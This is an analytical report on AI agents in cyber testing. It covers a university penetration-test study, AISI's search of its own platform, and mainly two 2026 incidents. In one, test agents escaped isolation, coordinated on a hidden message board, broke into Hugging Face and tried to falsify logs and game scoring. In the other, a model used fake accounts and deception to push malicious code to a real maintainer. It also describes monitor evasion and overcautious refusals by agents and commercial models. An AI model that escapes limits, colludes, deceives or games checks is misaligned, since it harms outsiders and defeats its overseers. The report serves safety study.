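Isolating a test matters more when the test might produce a zero-day. Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. OpenAI gave Astra web access in the specialists' tests, so safety there depended more on supervision. OpenAI says it monitors all of Astra's tool use inside the company and alerts staff who can stop the work.

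### ARTEMIS on a university network

A laboratory copy of a product lacks the staff, customers and neglected machines that surround the product in real use. To include these, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested AI agents on the computer science networks of a large research university. Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The networks had about 8,000 machines and were in use during the test.

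The researchers paid ten professional testers $2,000 each, gave them ordinary student accounts, and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The researchers also ran several existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, which they built themselves. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises the work and hands out tasks to others, and a separate step checks each finding before submission. Two versions of ARTEMIS, using different models, ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

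The university's policy for reporting security flaws gave the testers legal protection and prohibited destructive actions. A researcher watched each agent at all times, and a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. They could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its computer or cutting its connection. They saw no agent leave the permitted area or do anything unsafe, and the university repaired every flaw before the study appeared.

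The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one of the ten professionals. Of the 11 findings it submitted, 9 were valid, compared with 6 of 11 for the weaker version. Eight of the professionals raised no false alarms. One of ARTEMIS's mistakes was to report that standard passwords had worked when the website had sent it back to the login page.

The ranking uses the researchers' own formula, which gives findings points for seriousness and for technical difficulty. The better version of ARTEMIS would also have come second on seriousness alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings, so its high placing depends little on the formula. But each version ran only once, against ten people, and the winner had studied the network before the official start. Another run might have placed ARTEMIS several positions higher or lower.

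The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional, who costs about $60. Lin and colleagues emphasise the lower cost of the other version, which was $18 an hour, but that version came seventh. Neither version's cost includes the wages of the researcher who had to watch it or the staff who had to sort out its false alarms.

The study is also one of the few to compare puzzles directly with a real network. On Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a simpler system. Anyone who saw only those scores would have expected the two systems to do equally well on the university's network, but there the same model scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. Better organisation made almost no difference on short puzzles but seems to have mattered greatly on a large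 network, where CyAgent stopped in under two hours.

Two other agents found nothing because they refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models without any refusals.

ARTEMIS missed some flaws that people found. When the researchers later gave one version hints about four of these, it found each of them at least once. As with the web applications in AgentCyberRange, knowing where to look was harder than carrying out the attack. ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical programs, and missed a serious flaw that required using one, which eight of the ten professionals found. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open its page.

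The project received an unrestricted gift from OpenAI. This probably did not bias the results in favour of the company's products, since the version that came second used an Anthropic model for most of its work. All the models date from 2025, so the study is weak evidence of what the best agents could do on such a network now.

### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

AISI tested a copy of a real system to reduce the danger to its users. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. The staging copy, which engineers use to try out changes, had the same defences as the platform that researchers use, but it was completely separate and held no real data. The test assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work.

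AISI tried three methods. In the first, a model read the platform's source code and listed possible weaknesses. In the second, an autonomous agent probed the staging copy. In the third, a security specialist worked with a model, approved each action before the model took it, and personally followed up the most promising leads.

Reading the code produced the most warnings of serious flaws, but many described deliberate choices or problems that another part of the system already prevented. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell which were real flaws, so this method took the most human time even though it was the easiest to start.

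The autonomous agent and the specialist's model both found a way to reach other researchers' data by combining five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens. These figures exclude staff time, which must have cost far more. A criminal would also need time and skill, but could spend £150 on each of many organisations and would need to succeed with only one.

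AISI also checked whether its own defences detected the attack. A basic commercial alert system flagged nothing that the autonomous agent did. A more advanced one flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour as abnormal. So the NCSC's expectation that defenders can detect AI-run attacks would have been wrong for an organisation with only the basic system.

### What permission and supervision change

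Permission makes it possible to test a real network, but it affects how the defenders behave. At the university, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the agents lost nothing by being easy to detect. The study therefore shows which weaknesses the agents could find, but not how far they would have got without permission.

The rules of a permitted test also restrict the attackers. The university banned attempts to deceive staff or students and anything that might lock people out of their accounts or interrupt a service, and it put outside suppliers off limits. Criminals don't follow such rules, so the restrictions make the agents look less dangerous than they would be in a real attack, while tolerant defenders make them look more dangerous. The study doesn't show which effect was larger.

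Supervisors who only watch need not alter the result. The university researchers never had to stop an agent, so their presence probably made little difference to what it achieved. In AISI's third method, the specialist's approval and judgement were part of the attack, which made it an AI-assisted operation. The autonomous agent found the same five-step path, so the specialist's guidance was evidently not essential to finding it.

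Scoring a test is harder when a supervisor intervenes. Suppose a supervisor stops an agent one step from its goal because that step might crash a server. Counting the attempt as a failure would understate the agent's ability, but excluding it would discard some of the test's most revealing evidence. Testers should report such cases separately, with the reason for stopping.

Testers could restore normal defensive behaviour by keeping the test secret from the defenders, as European banks do under the ECB's procedure. With an AI agent, this would weaken a safeguard, because the IT staff who watched the university's network were one of its two main protections against an accident. The small group that knows about the test would have to watch the network's logs itself to guard against accidents. It could also record how long the defenders took to notice the agent and how they responded.

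A staging copy avoids most of the danger, but it is a poor place to measure detection, because almost any intruder activity stands out when there aren't thousands of ordinary users whose actions could hide it. AISI's advanced monitoring flagged, among other things, unexpected traffic from the staging copy, which might have attracted less attention on a platform full of researchers.

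## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026, which began in a test

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents came from a test that OpenAI was running on its own research systems. Unlike the university in the ARTEMIS study, Hugging Face had not agreed to let AI agents attack its network.

The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems built from real software flaws, including some in Linux and in Chrome's V8, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. For each problem, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to recover a flag. OpenAI ran the test with safeguards off to find the upper limit of its models' abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents and let some work for days. OpenAI intended all the agents to work separately and without internet access.

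Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, and never planned to release it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

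### From the first warnings to the public disclosure

OpenAI later traced the first signs to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal system. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and saw that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the same system, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the system, and OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the system, blocked the routes it knew about, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its importance.

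Over the next few days, agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to leave their test environment, and on 11 July they entered Hugging Face's production network.

Hugging Face noticed the intruders through an AI system that sorts its security alerts, and shut them out on 13 July, about two days after they got in. Most of that time fell on a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run from beginning to end by AI agents, but the company did not know which model they used or who was responsible.

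Safeguards also got in the way of the investigation, although the attacking agents had run with theirs off. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse its log of more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the log was full of attack commands, and it could not get their safeguards lifted in time. It instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours.

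On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later an alert drew OpenAI's attention to its own network, where agents had gained administrator access to a group of research computers. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The investigators contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of those credentials during its response to the attack. Hugging Face learned who was responsible a week after it had ended the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

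### The damage

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process data for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories, obtained limited internal data, and collected credentials for other company systems, including the messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into public datasets. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but nobody adopted it.

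Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, or the software it distributes. When it published its disclosure, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data.

According to OpenAI, the agents used or read four accounts on four other services. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

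### Where the accounts differ

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and announced it. The July statement did not mention the warnings in May and June, which OpenAI disclosed in August.

OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the agents, but Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had already mostly subsided. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the researchers identified as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers do not know why. The damage is therefore weak evidence of what the agents could have done with another day.

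The accounts also give different motives. In July OpenAI described the agents as intent on stealing the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because they had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. The agents expected the scoring program to check whether they had used the intended flaw, and hoped to find a way to deceive it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still called the search for solutions a primary driver, but agreed that most of the agents already had the correct flag. It also revealed that OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent got the flag, so the agents had nothing to gain from breaking into Hugging Face.

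The accounts also disagree about whether the agents succeeded in falsifying records of their actions. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. Both findings might be correct if OpenAI's monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but neither account makes clear whether they do.

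OpenAI said that Astra was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face. According to its technical report, a different internal model from Astra's family took part in the separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

The METR and Redwood investigation is the best independent evidence, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't run the research model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

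### Why the agents went so far

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, so many of its problems may have no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so each was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

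The difficulty of the tasks and the research model's training both contributed. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason, and an agent with an impossible task has a reason to keep going. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting around the limits of its tasks, and that the model did this more as training went on. A model trained differently might have reported that the task was impossible and stopped.

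The agents also influenced one another. About 1,200 used the message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, but it treated another agent's posted go-ahead as permission and continued. Others recognised the attack as unethical and refused to join. The instructions for individual tasks did not cover this situation because OpenAI had not expected the agents to meet.

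### Why the test also failed as a measurement

ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether a model can turn a particular flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's version counted any correct flag as a success, so an agent could have passed by finding a shortcut instead of attacking the program. Wijk and colleagues point out that the agents on the message board could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already knew how to produce.

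This may have happened before, judging by the published figures. If 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved as intended, that is about 270 to 360 tasks, but only 198 had never been solved. Either the developers' estimate is too high, or models had passed at least 70 tasks in some other way.

Impossible tasks also make an honest score hard to interpret, because a reader who doesn't know about them would underestimate the model. In September OpenAI reported that Astra solved 42.4% of ExploitGym and Sol 30.3%. If 35% of the tasks are impossible, Astra solved about 65% of the solvable ones, assuming it solved them in the intended way.

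Secret cooperation through the message board also makes a success rate a poor measure of ability, because one agent's discovery can produce hundreds of successes. Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the others. Their failures would have counted as inability, even though they had given up their own chance of success.

The agents broke into the network of a working company with real defenders, so the intrusion is better evidence of operational performance, which the test was not designed to measure, than any ExploitGym score. But it does not show how often such an attack would succeed or how much computing it would take, because hundreds of agents shared their work and nobody had set a fair starting point or a budget for attacking Hugging Face.

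### The honeypot evaluation

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its task in similar circumstances. The company took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second copy of the flag as bait, called a honeypot, in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. Getting the second flag takes real effort, so an agent is unlikely to do it by accident.

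On Astra's launch page, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, violated the scope in 48.2% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort, and an appendix on a slightly updated version of the test gives 59.6%. OpenAI does not explain the difference between 48.2% and 55.4%, but the gap between the models is very large with any of the three figures. Astra also solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately, so it had not stopped attempting them.

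On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI qualified this result. It wrote that the absence of attacks in the test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. The test used only two planted services and unusually difficult puzzles, so it provides limited evidence about other tasks. OpenAI also said that it had penalised cheating on other tasks but had not trained Astra on honeypots of this kind. This makes the result more impressive, because Astra had to apply what it had learned to a new situation.

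Astra may have behaved well because it suspected a test. In its reasoning, it often considered whether the task was intentionally impossible. Sol reasoned about whether the honeypot was a plant and still often attacked it, so suspicion alone does not guarantee good behaviour. But Astra's suspicion makes its restraint harder to interpret. The critical commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suggests that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign.

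AISI got a less reassuring result in a simulation that OpenAI included in the system card. Astra was given a difficult cyber test where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. It attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 attempts, or 12%. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. Other models simulated every response, and Astra often considered that the environment might not be real, so it might behave differently on a real network. Even so, the result shows that the zero on the honeypot test does not carry over to every similar situation.

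Even a low remaining rate of violations would matter because companies run these tests at large scale. If a model went out of bounds once in a thousand attempts, a honeypot test with 300 attempts would record no violations about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), but a run of 20,000 agents would produce about 20 violations. In July, one agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board.

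### The pauses and the new controls

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on 20 July and all training and use of the research model five days later. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

The pause in Astra's development was narrower. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. OpenAI paused only internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It released the model on 3 September.

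The new requirements add several barriers between a test and the internet, so that one failure should not let an agent out. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run that raised the alert on 27 June. OpenAI is also training its models to report impossible tasks and stop.

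Outside testers needed similar changes. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more tests in which its models had gone out of bounds, one at AISI and one at Irregular. In the Irregular test, as in Anthropic's incidents, a model broke into a real website through an internet connection left open by mistake. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or reduced safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, passwords, monitoring and conditions for stopping. Three days later it said it would give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work, but it did not say whether a tester who ignored them would lose access to its models.

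### A lapse in isolation or a growing problem

There is a good case that the intrusion was a correctable lapse. OpenAI had warnings in May and June and could have stopped the runs. It already had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced attacks on systems outside the task, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and testers can change all three.

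Other evidence suggests that isolation becomes less reliable as models improve. After the crash in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and closed the routes it had found, but agents reached the internet again within about two days. OpenAI's agents had to find flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, whereas at Irregular somebody had left a connection open. More capable models are better at finding such flaws. Three of the 22 targets in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench were programs that control outgoing connections. Astra got through one of these three, and Sol got through none.

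Other cases also make the event look less rare. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count mixes minor and serious cases and comes without a total number of runs, so it cannot show whether escapes are becoming more common.

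Weak isolation and unheeded warnings explain different parts of the event. Better isolation might have delayed the agents, but a sufficiently capable model may find a flaw in any barrier made of ordinary software. The failure to act on warnings explains why the problem lasted for weeks and reached another company. OpenAI's new controls are mostly designed on the assumption that any single barrier may fail, and they rely on monitoring to catch what gets through.

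Monitoring has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to try. OpenAI also found that merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning, which occasionally let it evade monitors that read only the reasoning. If this trend continues, isolation and monitoring will become less dependable as models become more capable.

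Testers also have to choose their safeguards before they know how capable a new model is, because the test is how they find out. They can reduce the danger by starting with short runs and few agents, checking that some tasks are solvable, and increasing the budget only after reading what the agents did. The first results would be less complete, since tests with small budgets understate what a model can do. In July OpenAI instead restarted with tens of thousands of agents only days after the agents had crashed one of its systems.

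## The UK test that reached a real software project

On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, AI agents in an AISI test began acting against outsiders. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they had nothing to break out of.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one, running seven models a total of 122 times. AISI allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Both choices were common practice. Nobody had told the models to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the wider internet.

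The most serious run involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model released in June. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model first tried permitted methods and failed. It then guessed that the target used software from GitHub, a website where developers share code, and picked a project unrelated to the test. It submitted a change containing malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on.

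Another developer examined the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted the change.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. By then the agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 continued its attack until it ran out of tokens, so the worst run may have ended before anyone could stop it.

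AISI says its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the people the agents had contacted. AISI also concedes that in several cases a vigilant person, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the attack.

AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among the 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs. Mythos 5 was clearly the worst, but its nine runs are not independent evidence, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

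### Replaying the attack

AISI published a study of the incident on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it mistook them for part of the test. While working, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". But it had also written that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

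The researchers restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They changed the information given to the model by editing the summary that replaces the earlier record in a long run. They first removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the scope of the test and that the attack would affect real people. Another AI model generated the responses to Mythos 5's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

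The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When they asked it directly instead of letting it work, about four clarifications were enough for most of its answers to state that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. That is still worrying, but it suggests that the model mostly obeyed an explicit prohibition while ignoring facts that implied one. The edited summary still listed the attack as a possible next step alongside the warning. Testers would normally put limits in the original instructions, where a model might give them more weight.

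The replays also began in the middle of an attack, after the model had contacted the maintainer. They therefore show whether it would stop, not whether it would have started had it known the facts from the beginning. This difference may be large. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once begun.

Other models also acted against their stated judgement. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, clearly acted against their answers.

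A tester who interviewed Mythos 5 about whether it would be wrong to attack this maintainer could have received a good answer and formed far too favourable a view of how it would act. This gap between its answers and its actions might be useful for supervision, since a system could put the question to a separate copy of the model before allowing an action that affects outsiders. The copy should not have worked on the attack, because the longer Mythos 5 went on attacking, the more likely it became to answer that the maintainer was simulated.

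### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that would let it finish the task. They identified 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. In a common one, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human developers use such assistants. Another, circular argument was that the test must have a solution and the other routes looked blocked, so this project must be part of the test.

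All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which the researchers take as a sign of bias. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and a model would need bad arguments only to reach the wrong conclusion. A fairer test would include some cases with a simulated maintainer, to see whether the model made equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

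The change over time is better evidence. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more convinced that the maintainer was simulated, although most of what it observed suggested otherwise. In 18 of 25 replays, Opus 5, another Anthropic model, judged that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the test. It found evidence for a link in only one. Opus 5 also classified the results of all the replays.

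The maintainer in the replays was in fact simulated. If Mythos 5 had noticed this, its behaviour would be weak evidence of how it treats real people. Only 9% of the replays show it considering whether the responses it received might be simulated, so awareness of the simulation probably does not explain the result.

### Why newer models attacked less

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model faces a difficult cyber task after earlier attempts have failed. The test measures how often the model tries to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Unlike the replays, the scenarios show whether a model will start such an attack.

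| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
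| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column shows that the two zeros have different causes. Opus 5.5 usually held back because it judged the attack to be wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 usually did so because it expected the attack to be too difficult. A more capable model that decided on the same basis as GPT-5.5 might go ahead. Opus 4.8's 8% is probably too low, because the model reached the limit on how much text it could hold in about three-quarters of its runs.

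Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but their output also mentioned more often that their behaviour might be under test. Mythos 5's output mentioned this in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum.

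A rough calculation favours Anthropic's explanation. If Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, it would have to suspect a test in more than 99% of runs to explain the whole drop to 0.3%. Suspecting one in half of runs would lower the rate only to about 30%. Almost universal suspicion is possible, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

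### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's study. Alignment means whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend, including by respecting limits. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

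Anthropic also examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds. In six, the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the test's own computer. In five, it tried to hide instructions for an AI that it expected to review its code. XenoSpectrum found no confirmed case of these attempts leading to a break-in. The deception in the most serious run was therefore part of a wider pattern of trying forbidden methods.

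Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared, but they shared transcripts and findings while they worked, so their conclusions are not fully independent. Each also had an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic built the model and AISI ran the test. AISI is giving METR access to the transcripts for an outside review.

Anthropic had already studied its own four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those tests, Claude's instructions had given it a reason to treat real companies as fictional. AISI did not falsely tell Mythos 5 that it was offline, which makes the model's mistake harder to excuse.

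Finding such cases afterwards is also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It later searched roughly 481 million and found no others as serious. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the four, because the model's reasoning made the attack sound harmless.

### GPT-6 Astra and the effect of a clear rule

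AISI had used an earlier version of the 100-scenario test on Astra in September. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, close to the 32% in October. The AISI simulation in OpenAI's system card gave a lower rate, 12%. The rates may differ because the tests used different scenarios or because AISI counted attacks differently.

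Astra was especially willing to treat an automatic reply as permission. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, it asked at least once for approval of a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, the software sent the same automatic message telling it to continue using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automatic. Many tests of AI agents use such messages to keep an unattended run going, and these tests would be safer if the message stated that it does not approve anything.

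The researchers then added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In these ten scenarios, the number of runs with an attack on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. As with Mythos 5, a clear rule prevented most of the attacks but not all, so testers have good reason to include one but not to rely on it.

Astra's results are hard to interpret because it usually recognised the simulation. In the October study, it stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for every other model. It might have been more careful if it had thought real people were involved. Souly and colleagues accept that recognising the simulation may explain some of Astra's attacks, but point out that the attacks still broke the instructions.

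### Breaking the rules to pass a test

AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* on 21 July, a week before its security team raised the alarm. The analysis found cheating in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations. The July incident shows how such cheating can endanger people outside the test as well as spoil a measurement.

Cheating inflates a score when any correct flag counts as a success, as in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. Suppose a model finds the flag in 35 of 100 attempts, 20 times by the intended route and 15 times by a forbidden shortcut. The published score would be 35%. Counting the shortcuts as failures would give 20%, but that might be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks by the intended route if it had kept trying. Its success rate without the shortcut is somewhere between 20% and 35%, and only a test that blocks the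 shortcut can narrow that range.

The same shortcut can harm outsiders if it runs through a system that the testers do not own. A model looking for any way to reach the flag may find a forbidden machine inside the range or a stranger's project on the internet. If the scoring program gives both routes the same score as a legitimate solution, the testers cannot tell from the score that anything went wrong.

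Breaking the rules can also lower a model's score. Mythos 5 spent the rest of its token budget attacking the maintainer's project, which had no connection with AISI's test. The attack could have hurt a stranger, and even if it had succeeded, it would probably have brought the model no closer to the flag. The failed attempt alone doesn't show how dangerous the model was or how well it might have done if it had stayed within the range.

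Mistakes in AISI's instructions made the scores even harder to interpret. In some runs, the instructions put a network off limits that the model needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack that network anyway in 7 of 10 such runs. A model that followed the instructions would have failed those runs, because the intended solution required using that network. But AISI found that some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain the incident.

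### Mistaking a test for reality, and reality for a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so its good results may be misleading. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may harm people while believing that no real people are affected. Testers have trouble correcting both problems at once. A more convincing simulation makes the model less likely to notice the test and behave better because of it. But a model that has met many convincing simulations has more reason to doubt that an unfamiliar person or company is real.

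Mythos 5's starting assumption that its targets were simulated was reasonable, because it had been told it was in a hacking competition and most of what surrounded it was invented. But even a well-founded belief can be a poor basis for an attack. If an agent attacks only targets that it is 95% sure are simulated, and its estimates are accurate, it will still hit about 50 real targets in 1,000 attacks. An agent can avoid this by leaving alone everything outside its instructions, whatever it believes about its surroundings.

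The confusion also occurs outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use, which would be 7,600 in a million tasks. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model correctly states that it is in a simulation. This is sensible because a model made the same statement before attacking a real person. Models may still behave badly more or less often in simulations than in real use.

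AISI (2026) adds in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. It is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. Without internet access, AISI learns less from its tests about what an attacker could do with full internet access.

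## AI-run attacks observed outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies who use AI have full internet access and target working organisations, so their attacks provide a way to check what tests predict. Most of the public evidence about these attacks comes from companies that make AI models or sell security services.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into other organisations' networks. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

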